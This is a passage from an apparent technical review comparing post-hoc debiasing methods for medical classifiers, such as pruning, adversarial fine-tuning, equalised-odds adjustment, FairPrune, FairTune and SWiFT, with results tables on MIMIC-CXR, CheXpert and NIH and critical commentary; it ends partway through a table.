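Marcinkevičs and colleagues compared their two methods with four others. One of the four, random perturbation, is a deliberately crude benchmark from Savani and colleagues. It makes 101 versions of the classifier by multiplying every weight by a random number close to 1, then keeps the version with the best balanced accuracy among those with a small enough gap.

Adversarial fine-tuning, also from Savani and colleagues, trains a second network, the critic. The adversary described in the previous section predicts a patient's sex, whereas this critic looks at a batch of images and predicts the size of the gap in that batch. Its prediction μ̂ is smooth, so it can replace the real gap in the loss:

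loss = max{1, 1 + λ(|μ̂| − ε + δ)} × cross-entropy

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is a safety margin. While the predicted gap is below ε − δ, the classifier trains as usual. Above that level, the loss grows with the gap. Training alternates between updating the critic and updating the classifier.

The other two comparison methods are output methods, which change only the classifier's decisions. Reject-option classification reverses decisions for disadvantaged patients whose scores fall near the threshold, where the classifier is least certain.

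Equalised-odds output adjustment comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. As *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) puts it in formal terms, the new decision is positive with a probability that depends only on the patient's group and the old decision. With two groups there are four such probabilities. If a group's flagged patients stay flagged with probability p₁, and its unflagged patients become flagged with probability p₀, the group's new rates are

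TPR′ = p₁ TPR + p₀ (1 − TPR)

FPR′ = p₁ FPR + p₀ (1 − FPR)

A linear program then finds the four probabilities that make both rates equal across groups at the lowest total cost of errors.

In the worked example from the first section, group A had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, and group B had 0.70 and 0.15. Randomly changing B's decisions cannot achieve A's rates, because B's decisions carry less information about who is ill. If a missed disease counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, the solution with the lowest weighted error leaves B alone and sets p₁ = 6/7 and p₀ = 1/14 for A. One in seven of A's flagged patients loses the flag at random, and one in fourteen of the others gains one. Missed disease in A rises from 40 patients to 60 and false alarms rise from 80 to 120, while nobody in B benefits, which makes this a pure case of levelling down. If the two kinds of error counted equally,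 flagging nobody would satisfy equalised odds with the fewest total errors, since disease is rare in both groups.

Hardt and colleagues present the loss of accuracy as an incentive to build a better model, because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker. That reasoning suits a bank, which loses money on bad lending decisions, but in diagnosis much of the harm falls on the patients of group A. Adjusting the scores can reduce accuracy less than adjusting finished decisions. A separate threshold for each group is enough to equalise true-positive rates, without randomising any decisions.

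### Results for sex on MIMIC-CXR

For the sex experiment, Marcinkevičs and colleagues trained networks to distinguish enlarged cardiomediastinum from "No Finding" on frontal MIMIC-CXR images. They used images of men for 75% of the training set, and this imbalance caused part of the sex gap. The debiasing and test sets were half men and half women. In all three sets, half the images showed the disease. A second experiment compared white patients with Hispanic or Latino patients, using pneumonia as the disease.

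| | Images for training | Images for debiasing | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 5,528 | 3,368 | 3,426 |
| Ethnicity | 3,984 | 930 | 1,122 |

They repeated everything on 20 random splits of the patients. The table gives results for VGG-16. Each gap is the signed difference in true-positive rate, followed by its standard deviation across the splits.

| | Sex: gap | Sex: balanced accuracy | Ethnicity: gap | Ethnicity: balanced accuracy |
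|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.77 | −0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Random perturbation | −0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.75 | −0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Reject-option classification | −0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.75 | −0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Equalised-odds adjustment | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | −0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.73 | −0.13 ± 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Pruning | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.71 |
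| Bias gradient descent/ascent | −0.01 ± 0.04 | 0.76 | −0.08 ± 0.06 | 0.71 |

Pruning and bias gradient descent/ascent both brought the average gap between the sexes to about zero and lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.01. On the second network, ResNet-18, bias gradient descent/ascent moved the gap from −0.05 to 0.00 without lowering balanced accuracy, while pruning moved it to −0.01 and lowered balanced accuracy by 0.02.

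The improvement in any one network is smaller than these averages suggest, because positive and negative gaps cancel in the average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.04 imply a typical gap of about 0.03 in either direction, compared with 0.05 before debiasing. Some of the remaining gap is noise in the test set. With roughly 860 diseased images of each sex, the measured true-positive rates would differ by about 0.02 even if the underlying rates were equal.

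Reject-option classification had little chance of succeeding here, because Marcinkevičs and colleagues set it to bring the gap within 0.05 of zero and the baseline was already at that limit. Adversarial fine-tuning failed because the networks memorised the debiasing images. Balanced accuracy on the debiasing set was 0.97 for VGG-16 and 0.99 for ResNet-18, compared with 0.73 on test patients.

These experiments measured only the difference in true-positive rates. Marcinkevičs and colleagues left out demographic parity because equal shares of positive results may have no clinical relevance. They also did not report false-positive rates by sex, so readers cannot assess equalised odds, and a method could have closed the gap in true-positive rates by creating one in false-positive rates. Yan and colleagues later retested several of these methods on CheXpert and NIH, as the next section describes.

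### Why the ethnicity gap stayed open

For pneumonia, only output adjustment closed the ethnicity gap of −0.14. Bias gradient descent/ascent left gaps of −0.08 on VGG-16 and −0.11 on ResNet-18. A strict accuracy floor cannot explain these remaining gaps, because the floor was 0.55, far below the baseline's 0.73.

Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that their methods overfitted because the debiasing set had only 930 images. Their figures support this. On the debiasing set, bias gradient descent/ascent reduced the VGG-16 gap to 0.00 and pruning reduced it to 0.01, but more than half of the original gap remained on new patients. A hospital that checked the result only on the debiasing set would have wrongly concluded that the gap was gone.

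They also point out that ethnicity is harder to detect from an X-ray than sex. A network that is not given the patient's group can treat groups differently only through what it infers from the image. Output adjustment avoids this difficulty because it is given the group. Ethnicity is also self-reported, which may add errors. Overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since an adversarial method that trained on all 3,984 training images left a gap of −0.13.

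### Age, and classifiers that start with a large gap

Marcinkevičs and colleagues tested age on tabular data rather than X-rays. One dataset was MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, where the network predicted death in hospital and the groups were patients aged 78 and over and those under 78. They debiased the network twice, once for each gap.

| | Parity gap | Balanced accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap | Balanced accuracy |
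|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.28 | 0.76 | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Reject-option classification | −0.05 | 0.63 | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| Equalised-odds adjustment | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | −0.04 | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.71 |
| Pruning | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Bias gradient descent/ascent | −0.01 | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.75 |

Bias gradient descent/ascent lowered balanced accuracy by 0.04 when closing the parity gap and by 0.01 when closing the equal-opportunity gap. This difference would be expected if death is more common among the oldest patients. Marcinkevičs and colleagues themselves doubt that parity by age is clinically relevant.

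These results may not carry over to X-rays, because the network was much smaller and the debiasing set had 7,199 patients, about twice as many examples as in the X-ray experiment on sex.

The results also depend on the size of the initial gap. In a simulation where Marcinkevičs and colleagues could set the link between group and disease, pruning and bias gradient descent/ascent both reduced an equal-opportunity gap of −0.22 to −0.02 or less, and balanced accuracy fell by at most 0.01. When the gap began at −0.50, balanced accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.62 with pruning and 0.64 with bias gradient descent/ascent. The average gap was still near zero, but its standard deviation across runs was about 0.1. Some of the lost accuracy was unavoidable, because part of the baseline's accuracy came from using the link between group and disease. In another simulation, pruning reduced balanced accuracy from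 0.87 to 0.60 and still left a parity gap of −0.18. Marcinkevičs and colleagues advise retraining from scratch or adjusting the outputs when the initial gap is large.

The size of that gap depends partly on chance. Savani and colleagues trained the same network from ten random starting points on data about bank customers, with age as the sensitive attribute. Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.002, but the equal-opportunity gap had a standard deviation of 0.051. A developer who trained several networks and measured the gap in each might find one with a smaller gap without any debiasing.

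### Comparison with an adversary during training

In an appendix, Marcinkevičs and colleagues describe training networks from scratch with an adversary whose task was to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's output. On MIMIC-CXR, the results were close to those of bias gradient descent/ascent.

| | Adversary during training: gap | Balanced accuracy | Bias gradient descent/ascent: gap | Balanced accuracy |
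|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, VGG-16 | 0.00 ± 0.03 | 0.75 | −0.01 ± 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Sex, ResNet-18 | −0.01 ± 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.00 ± 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Ethnicity, VGG-16 | −0.13 ± 0.05 | 0.71 | −0.08 ± 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Ethnicity, ResNet-18 | −0.13 ± 0.07 | 0.71 | −0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.73 |

The post-hoc method did at least as well on balanced accuracy in every row, and was far more stable when debiasing ResNet-18 by sex. But the comparison favours it. The adversarial networks were trained only on the training set, in which three-quarters of the images came from the advantaged group. The post-hoc method started from a network trained on those same images, then also used the debiasing set, which was split evenly between the groups. The experiment therefore shows that a hospital with its own balanced images can match this form of adversarial training, but not which approach makes better use of the same data.

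*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, when a model can use all the available features, building equalised odds into training generally gives better performance than adjusting an unconstrained model's outputs, and never worse. In the ethnicity results, however, only output adjustment closed the gap. This does not contradict the theorem, because the adversarially trained networks did not receive ethnicity as an input, and a network trained on 4,000 images is unlikely to be the optimal one that the theorem describes.

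### FairPrune: deleting weights that matter more to one group

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *FairPrune*, also remove parts of a trained network, but they remove individual weights, and they use a different test of which ones to remove. A weight's saliency is an estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight became zero:

saliency = ½ h θ²

where θ is the weight and h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to it. The formula assumes that training has finished, so that the first derivative is about zero, and that weights act independently. Wu and colleagues calculate h separately for each group, and rank the weights by

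s = ½ θ² (h_worse − β h_better)

where "worse" and "better" refer to the worse-served and better-served groups. They delete the few per cent of weights with the lowest s, recalculate, and repeat until the gap is small enough. With β = 0.2, a weight with a saliency of 1 for the worse-served group and 6 for the better-served one has s = 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.2. A useless weight has s = 0. The method would therefore delete the useful weight first, because doing so harms the better-served group more.

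The formula makes levelling down part of the objective, and the results show this effect. Wu and colleagues tested the method on two skin image datasets.

| | Recall, better-served group | Recall, worse-served group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, baseline | 0.733 (women) | 0.684 (men) | 0.049 |
| By sex, half of the weights deleted | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.001 |
| By skin tone, baseline | 0.581 (dark) | 0.495 (light) | 0.086 |
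| By skin tone, 35% of the weights deleted | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.042 |

The difference by sex almost disappeared because women's recall fell by 0.059, while men's fell by only 0.009. Wu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the gap closes with little loss to the worse-served group, whereas adversarial training, in their view, harms both groups. Still, FairPrune slightly lowered worst-group recall in both classifiers.

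### FairTune: searching for which layers to fine-tune

Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) point out in *FairTune* that a large network can classify its training images almost perfectly. The gaps between groups on those images are then close to zero, so a fairness penalty has nothing left to correct. A gap appears only on new patients, if what the network learned carries over less well to one group. Dutt and colleagues demonstrate this problem on a small collection of eye images and try to remedy it by limiting how much of the network can change.

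The classifier is a vision transformer with 12 blocks, each with three parts: an attention layer, a small conventional network and normalisation layers. A 36-bit mask records whether each part may change (1) or must keep its original weights (0), which allows about 69 billion combinations. In the search, an outer loop proposes a mask and a learning rate, and an inner loop fine-tunes the permitted parts with ordinary cross-entropy. The outer loop then measures worst-group AUC on validation images and uses the result to propose a better mask, stopping unpromising attempts early.

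FairTune only loosely fits the definition of a post-hoc method, because it starts with a network trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet and turns it into a chest X-ray classifier during the same fine-tuning. A hospital would need a full training set and considerable computing time to use it. On a collection of skin images, FairTune's search took 48 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14 hours for carefully tuned ordinary fine-tuning.

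For CheXpert, Dutt and colleagues ran 40 attempts on a tenth of the images and then trained on the full training set with the best mask. They used "No Finding" as the label and split the age groups at 60. In the table, "all layers" is ordinary fine-tuning, the baseline, and "head only" keeps the ImageNet feature extractor fixed. The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR.

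| | All layers | Head only | FairPrune | FairTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | | | | |
| Overall AUC | 0.855 | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.875 |
| Worst-group AUC | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.756 | 0.838 |
| AUC gap | 0.059 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0.233 | 0.221 | 0.514 | 0.234 |
| Demographic-parity gap | 0.074 | 0.066 | 0.321 | 0.171 |
| **Sex** | | | | |
| Overall AUC | 0.858 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.882 |
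| Worst-group AUC | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.785 | 0.865 |
| AUC gap | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.101 |
| Demographic-parity gap | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.124 | 0.083 |

FairTune raised worst-group AUC by 0.015 for age and 0.024 for sex, which is the opposite of levelling down. Fine-tuning only the attention layers achieved part of that gain without a search, with worst-group AUCs of 0.823 for age and 0.850 for sex. The AUC gap between the sexes widened because the better-served sex gained more.

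The parity gap grew from 0.074 to 0.171 for age and from 0.024 to 0.083 for sex, but the equalised-odds gaps barely changed. This is probably because the difference in false-positive rates widened while the difference in true-positive rates, which may have been the larger of the two, did not. "No Finding" is rare in CheXpert, so the share of patients predicted positive for it depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If the difference in false-positive rates did widen, the change matters clinically, because a false positive for "No Finding" means that disease was missed.

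Dutt and colleagues reply that a useless classifier can satisfy both parity and equalised odds, and that any method with smaller gaps than FairTune has lower overall and worst-group AUC. This is a good reason not to optimise the gaps alone, but the increase could still be harmful because AUC does not measure errors at a threshold.

The increase in the parity gap also depended on the starting network. When Dutt and colleagues started with a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, FairTune improved every measure over ordinary fine-tuning. For age, worst-group AUC rose from 0.815 to 0.851, the equalised-odds gap fell from 0.341 to 0.144, and the parity gap fell from 0.102 to 0.092. For sex, worst-group AUC rose from 0.831 to 0.855, the equalised-odds gap fell from 0.126 to 0.101, and the parity gap fell from 0.089 to 0.075. FairTune therefore raised AUC with both starting networks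 but reduced the parity gap only with this one.

When Dutt and colleagues applied FairPrune to CheXpert, it lowered worst-group AUC by 0.067 for age and 0.056 for sex, and widened the equalised-odds and parity gaps for both. They used a different kind of network from the one Wu and colleagues used, so a better-adapted version might do less harm, but the result gives no reason to expect the method to work on chest X-rays.

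### Replacing the head with XGBoost

Mottez and colleagues keep the feature extractor fixed and train a new head. They took a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert, reduced its features to a smaller set retaining 95% of their variance, and trained a separate XGBoost classifier for each of four findings: cardiomegaly, lung opacity, edema and pleural effusion. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The head has about 20,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 8 million in the full network.

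Nothing in XGBoost's own training refers to sex or age. Fairness enters through the choice of settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, which Mottez and colleagues picked to maximise

AUPRC − (AUPRC gap by sex + AUPRC gap by age + AUPRC gap by race)

on validation data. Before debiasing, the gaps averaged 1.6 percentage points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. The new head narrowed all three and kept overall AUPRC the same or better, and a ResNet-50 gave similar results. The benefit was not peculiar to XGBoost. Logistic regression, which resembles the original head, also reduced the sex and age gaps, though it did less for race.

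They then retrained the whole DenseNet-121 in four ways: weighted sampling, adversarial training, targeted augmentation, and active learning, which repeatedly adds the images the network is least certain about to the training set.

The XGBoost head alone reduced the gaps about as much as these methods or more. Each method worked better when combined with the XGBoost head than when applied to the full network. Combining the head with active learning, which began with 15,000 images and added 2,000 in each of ten rounds, reduced the sex, age and race gaps the most, both on CheXpert and out-of-distribution on MIMIC-CXR. This is one of the few post-hoc results with evidence from a second hospital.

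The age result is hard to interpret because AUPRC rises with prevalence, and all four findings are more common in older patients. A classifier that ranks patients equally well in both age groups will therefore tend to show an AUPRC gap, and closing that gap completely could mean ranking older patients less well. This problem affects the sex result less, since prevalence barely differs between women and men for three of the four findings.

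Mottez and colleagues report equalised odds only once, for pleural effusion in women of different races.

| Share of disease missed | White | Asian | Black | Equalised-odds gap, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.159 | 0.136 | 0.154 | 0.023 |
| After | 0.149 | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.010 |

The gap more than halved, mainly because the classifier missed less disease in white and Black women. The miss rate for Asian women rose by 0.003. Mottez and colleagues intended these thresholds to keep recall above 0.95, but the miss rates correspond to a recall of about 0.85, so the example does not describe the high-sensitivity setting. They give no equivalent figures for sex or age.

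Training a new head leaves the network's features unchanged. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the original features with an AUC of 0.93 and age group with an AUC of 0.82, so any head trained on them can use the same information. Mottez and colleagues acknowledge that retraining only the last layer may not fully remove a network's reliance on shortcuts.

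## Nine debiasing methods compared on CheXpert and NIH

Yan and colleagues applied nine post-hoc methods to the same chest X-ray classifiers, then tested them on images from two hospitals that had supplied none of the training or debiasing data. Their own method, SWiFT, beat the baseline more often than the other eight did, but its only large gain was for age on CheXpert with one of the two networks. The methods' ranking usually differed between CheXpert and NIH.

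### The experiment

Yan and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish pneumothorax from "No Finding" on frontal MIMIC-CXR images. In each of five cross-validation folds, they trained on 61,502 images and held out 15,376. They drew the debiasing sets from the held-out images, using 14,950 for sex and 10,360 for age (split at 65). To balance a set, they kept every image from the smaller group and sampled the same number from the larger one, with the same proportion of pneumothorax.

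The two networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, started from ImageNet weights and trained for 100 passes through the data, and debiasing added 10 more. The test sets were 21,040 CheXpert images and 10,815 NIH images. NIH has about 60,000 images without findings, so the NIH test set is only part of what was available, and Yan and colleagues do not explain how they chose it.

This design tests whether a correction made with the developer's images still works at another hospital, a different setting from the one Marcinkevičs and colleagues had in mind.

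The task is also narrower than clinical reading. Pneumothorax is the only disease in the experiment, and a patient with pneumonia but no pneumothorax belongs to neither class, so the classifier never has to tell one disease from another. Nothing in the design stops a classifier from relying on chest drains.

Yan and colleagues report AUC, the demographic-parity gap and the equalised-odds gap. They do not state the decision threshold or which equalised-odds formula they used, so their values are comparable only with each other, and only if they used the same threshold rule and formula throughout.

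### Full fine-tuning and last-layer fine-tuning

| Method | Abbreviation in the SWiFT paper | What it does to the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced fine-tuning | FullFT-RW | Trains all weights further on the balanced set |
| Penalised fine-tuning | FullFT-Reg | Trains all weights further on unbalanced images, with a fairness penalty |
| Balanced and penalised fine-tuning | FullFT-FDR | Combines the two |
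| Last-layer fine-tuning | LLFT | Trains only the head, with a fairness penalty |
| Bias gradient descent/ascent | DiffGda | Fine-tunes on a stand-in for the gap |
| FairPrune | FairPrune | Deletes weights that matter more to the better-served group |
| Unit pruning | DiffPrune | Switches off units that contribute most to the gap |
| BMFT | BMFT | Fine-tunes selected weights, then a new head |
| SWiFT | SWiFT | Fine-tunes weights by different amounts, then a partly reset head |

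The methods in the first two rows resemble the reweighting and regularisation methods from the section on training, but here they start from a finished classifier. Yan and colleagues credit balanced fine-tuning to Zhang and colleagues, who balanced the groups while training from scratch. Ten more passes may be too few to change a network much after 100 passes of ordinary training, so poor results in these rows are not evidence against debiasing during training.

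Penalised fine-tuning is credited to Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained a DenseNet-121 on five CheXpert findings and added an equalised-odds penalty for sex, calculated on either the training images or held-out ones. The figures are AUC gaps between the sexes, averaged over the five findings.

| | Validation images (about 44,700) | Test images (234) |
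|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on the training images | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty on the held-out validation images | 0.009 | 0.091 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that large networks overfit to fairness penalties. The test set alone is too small to support that conclusion, since its 234 images contain few cases of some findings. On the much larger validation set, the penalty on the training images did not change the gap, but it lowered average AUC from about 0.75 to 0.74.

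They also found that when they penalised differences in loss between the sexes, the average AUC gap by sex narrowed from 0.047 to 0.028 on the test images, but the differences between age groups grew for consolidation. Yan and colleagues did not check for this, so it is unknown whether their corrections for sex widened the age gap, or their corrections for age widened the sex gap.

Last-layer fine-tuning is meant to prevent overfitting by changing far fewer weights than training the whole network. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, trained a new head on a set with equal numbers from every combination of group and label, with a fairness penalty in the loss. They tested it on predicting blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the groups. Applying the penalty to the whole network gave an equalised-odds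 gap of 0.000 on the training photographs and 0.499 on new ones. With last-layer fine-tuning, the gaps were 0.031 and 0.107, and AUC on new photographs was 0.958 instead of 0.969.

### From BMFT to SWiFT

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used skin images to show the limits of retraining only the head. In their training images, coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. For lesions without a patch, retraining the head on balanced data raised accuracy on malignant ones from 64% to 86% but lowered it on benign ones from 94% to 78%. Some of the features the new head relied on responded to both lesions and patches, so the head could not use one signal without the other.

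In *BMFT*, Xue, Yan and colleagues (2024) therefore changed the feature extractor first. They scored every weight for its importance to bias and to prediction, and selected the half with the highest ratio of bias importance to prediction importance. They fine-tuned only those weights, then reset the whole head to zero and retrained it. They chose zero because Le and colleagues had found that 96% of the head's weights were zero after retraining on the skin images.

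SWiFT, from largely the same team, replaces the yes-or-no selection with a sliding scale and resets only part of the head:

1. Calculate each weight's importance for prediction and for bias on the debiasing set. Importance is the average squared derivative of a loss with respect to the weight, an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The prediction loss is cross-entropy, weighted so that diseased and healthy images count equally. The bias loss B is the difference between the groups in average log score among diseased patients, plus the same difference among healthy ones.
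2. Rescale both importances to run from 0 to 1 within each layer, and give each weight the mask value M = tanh(bias importance / prediction importance).
3. Freeze the head and fine-tune the feature extractor on β × cross-entropy + (1 − β) × B, with β close to 0. Multiply each weight's gradient by its M.
4. In the head, set to zero every weight whose M is at or above the head's average.
5. Freeze the feature extractor and fine-tune the head on the same loss, with β close to 1.

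A weight with a bias importance of 0.6 and a prediction importance of 0.3 has M = tanh(2) = 0.96, so it keeps almost all of its gradient. If those values are 0.1 and 0.5, M = tanh(0.2) = 0.20, and the weight keeps about a fifth of its gradient. The method is meant to change the weights that mainly contribute to bias and leave those useful for prediction nearly unchanged.

Because B takes the logarithm of the scores, it can respond most to differences among healthy patients whose scores are far below any likely threshold, where the differences change no decision. For example, scores of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by 2.3 in log score, but scores of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by only 0.4. Xue and colleagues had used the plain scores.

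### Results for sex

Values are means and standard deviations over the five folds. "Parity" is the demographic-parity gap and "odds" the equalised-odds gap.

**ResNet-50, sex**

| | CheXpert AUC | CheXpert parity | CheXpert odds | NIH AUC | NIH parity | NIH odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.871 ± 0.005 | 0.013 ± 0.006 | 0.013 ± 0.007 | 0.785 ± 0.012 | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 0.041 ± 0.016 |
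| Balanced | 0.865 ± 0.009 | 0.014 ± 0.006 | 0.014 ± 0.008 | 0.789 ± 0.011 | 0.032 ± 0.013 | 0.041 ± 0.015 |
| Penalised | 0.867 ± 0.007 | 0.011 ± 0.005 | 0.012 ± 0.007 | 0.789 ± 0.011 | 0.032 ± 0.016 | 0.038 ± 0.014 |
| Balanced and penalised | 0.865 ± 0.009 | 0.014 ± 0.006 | 0.014 ± 0.008 | 0.790 ± 0.011 | 0.032 ± 0.014 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Last-layer | 0.880 ± 0.006 | 0.014 ± 0.005 | 0.009 ± 0.004 | 0.786 ± 0.008 | 0.033 ± 0.009 | 0.048 ± 0.012 |
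| Bias gradient | 0.867 ± 0.008 | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.012 ± 0.008 | 0.788 ± 0.011 | 0.030 ± 0.015 | 0.040 ± 0.015 |
| FairPrune | 0.860 ± 0.008 | 0.019 ± 0.008 | 0.012 ± 0.004 | 0.781 ± 0.012 | 0.017 ± 0.010 | 0.035 ± 0.015 |
| Unit pruning | 0.855 ± 0.007 | 0.007 ± 0.004 | 0.009 ± 0.005 | 0.773 ± 0.022 | 0.014 ± 0.004 | 0.036 ± 0.016 |
| BMFT | 0.876 ± 0.005 | 0.004 ± 0.004 | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.797 ± 0.008 | 0.033 ± 0.014 | 0.036 ± 0.011 |
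| SWiFT | 0.880 ± 0.005 | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.007 ± 0.004 | 0.791 ± 0.011 | 0.040 ± 0.016 | 0.035 ± 0.008 |

**DenseNet-121, sex**

| | CheXpert AUC | CheXpert parity | CheXpert odds | NIH AUC | NIH parity | NIH odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.880 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.011 | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.803 ± 0.005 | 0.030 ± 0.008 | 0.027 ± 0.007 |
| Balanced | 0.880 ± 0.006 | 0.015 ± 0.011 | 0.011 ± 0.007 | 0.801 ± 0.005 | 0.033 ± 0.008 | 0.030 ± 0.007 |
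| Penalised | 0.879 ± 0.004 | 0.010 ± 0.007 | 0.011 ± 0.006 | 0.801 ± 0.005 | 0.034 ± 0.010 | 0.027 ± 0.008 |
| Balanced and penalised | 0.878 ± 0.005 | 0.008 ± 0.005 | 0.014 ± 0.008 | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.034 ± 0.008 | 0.029 ± 0.006 |
| Last-layer | 0.884 ± 0.004 | 0.019 ± 0.009 | 0.011 ± 0.006 | 0.795 ± 0.006 | 0.033 ± 0.009 | 0.029 ± 0.009 |
| Bias gradient | 0.875 ± 0.004 | 0.015 ± 0.016 | 0.013 ± 0.010 | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.034 ± 0.009 | 0.029 ± 0.008 |
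| FairPrune | 0.715 ± 0.113 | 0.018 ± 0.019 | 0.019 ± 0.020 | 0.796 ± 0.005 | 0.024 ± 0.011 | 0.024 ± 0.009 |
| Unit pruning | 0.879 ± 0.007 | 0.012 ± 0.011 | 0.009 ± 0.006 | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.029 ± 0.008 | 0.026 ± 0.006 |
| BMFT | 0.883 ± 0.005 | 0.011 ± 0.005 | 0.009 ± 0.009 | 0.805 ± 0.006 | 0.032 ± 0.008 | 0.026 ± 0.011 |
| SWiFT | 0.887 ± 0.003 | 0.009 ± 0.005 | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.805 ± 0.004 | 0.039 ± 0.004 | 0.027 ± 0.003 |

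The baseline gaps on CheXpert were only 0.010 to 0.013, so there was little to correct. If the test set held 5,000 pneumothorax images of each sex and the classifier truly detected 80% of both, the measured rates would still differ by about 0.006 on average by chance. Most of the differences between methods on CheXpert are smaller than that.

SWiFT raised CheXpert AUC by 0.009 with ResNet-50 and 0.007 with DenseNet-121. Last-layer fine-tuning also raised it by 0.009 with ResNet-50, so a gain of that size does not depend on changing the feature extractor. On NIH, SWiFT had the widest parity gap of the nine methods with both networks, about 0.009 wider than the baseline's. SWiFT's loss targets equalised odds, and the equalised-odds gap did narrow with ResNet-50, but a hospital that tracked only the share of patients flagged in each group would have seen the difference between groups grow.

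Unit pruning more than halved the ResNet-50 parity gap on NIH, but lowered AUC by 0.012 there and by 0.016 on CheXpert. FairPrune's DenseNet-121 result shows the risk of testing at only one hospital. The five pruned networks had a nearly normal AUC of 0.796 on NIH, but averaged 0.715 on CheXpert and varied widely from fold to fold.

The balanced and the balanced-and-penalised ResNet-50 have identical CheXpert results, including the standard deviations, so either the penalty had almost no effect or someone copied a row by mistake.

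### Results for age

**ResNet-50, age**

| | CheXpert AUC | CheXpert parity | CheXpert odds | NIH AUC | NIH parity | NIH odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.871 ± 0.005 | 0.109 ± 0.023 | 0.051 ± 0.011 | 0.785 ± 0.012 | 0.063 ± 0.024 | 0.078 ± 0.018 |
| Balanced | 0.871 ± 0.006 | 0.106 ± 0.023 | 0.050 ± 0.009 | 0.786 ± 0.011 | 0.061 ± 0.023 | 0.071 ± 0.016 |
| Penalised | 0.865 ± 0.007 | 0.098 ± 0.021 | 0.045 ± 0.006 | 0.790 ± 0.011 | 0.047 ± 0.020 | 0.077 ± 0.011 |
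| Balanced and penalised | 0.869 ± 0.006 | 0.098 ± 0.021 | 0.044 ± 0.005 | 0.788 ± 0.011 | 0.050 ± 0.020 | 0.071 ± 0.013 |
| Last-layer | 0.867 ± 0.014 | 0.119 ± 0.019 | 0.056 ± 0.015 | 0.782 ± 0.007 | 0.083 ± 0.014 | 0.081 ± 0.004 |
| Bias gradient | 0.862 ± 0.009 | 0.091 ± 0.027 | 0.044 ± 0.006 | 0.789 ± 0.011 | 0.050 ± 0.026 | 0.075 ± 0.012 |
| FairPrune | 0.837 ± 0.052 | 0.090 ± 0.029 | 0.044 ± 0.006 | 0.776 ± 0.010 | 0.071 ± 0.017 | 0.071 ± 0.025 |
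| Unit pruning | 0.865 ± 0.006 | 0.101 ± 0.013 | 0.042 ± 0.006 | 0.778 ± 0.016 | 0.054 ± 0.018 | 0.063 ± 0.016 |
| BMFT | 0.870 ± 0.004 | 0.108 ± 0.009 | 0.038 ± 0.008 | 0.791 ± 0.015 | 0.057 ± 0.011 | 0.066 ± 0.011 |
| SWiFT | 0.873 ± 0.003 | 0.059 ± 0.019 | 0.025 ± 0.008 | 0.792 ± 0.011 | 0.049 ± 0.017 | 0.062 ± 0.011 |

**DenseNet-121, age**

| | CheXpert AUC | CheXpert parity | CheXpert odds | NIH AUC | NIH parity | NIH odds |
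|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.880 ± 0.006 | 0.120 ± 0.011 | 0.048 ± 0.011 | 0.803 ± 0.005 | 0.071 ± 0.009 | 0.065 ± 0.013 |
| Balanced | 0.879 ± 0.004 | 0.124 ± 0.008 | 0.052 ± 0.008 | 0.799 ± 0.004 | 0.073 ± 0.006 | 0.068 ± 0.015 |
| Penalised | 0.875 ± 0.005 | 0.115 ± 0.008 | 0.044 ± 0.009 | 0.799 ± 0.005 | 0.050 ± 0.010 | 0.065 ± 0.024 |
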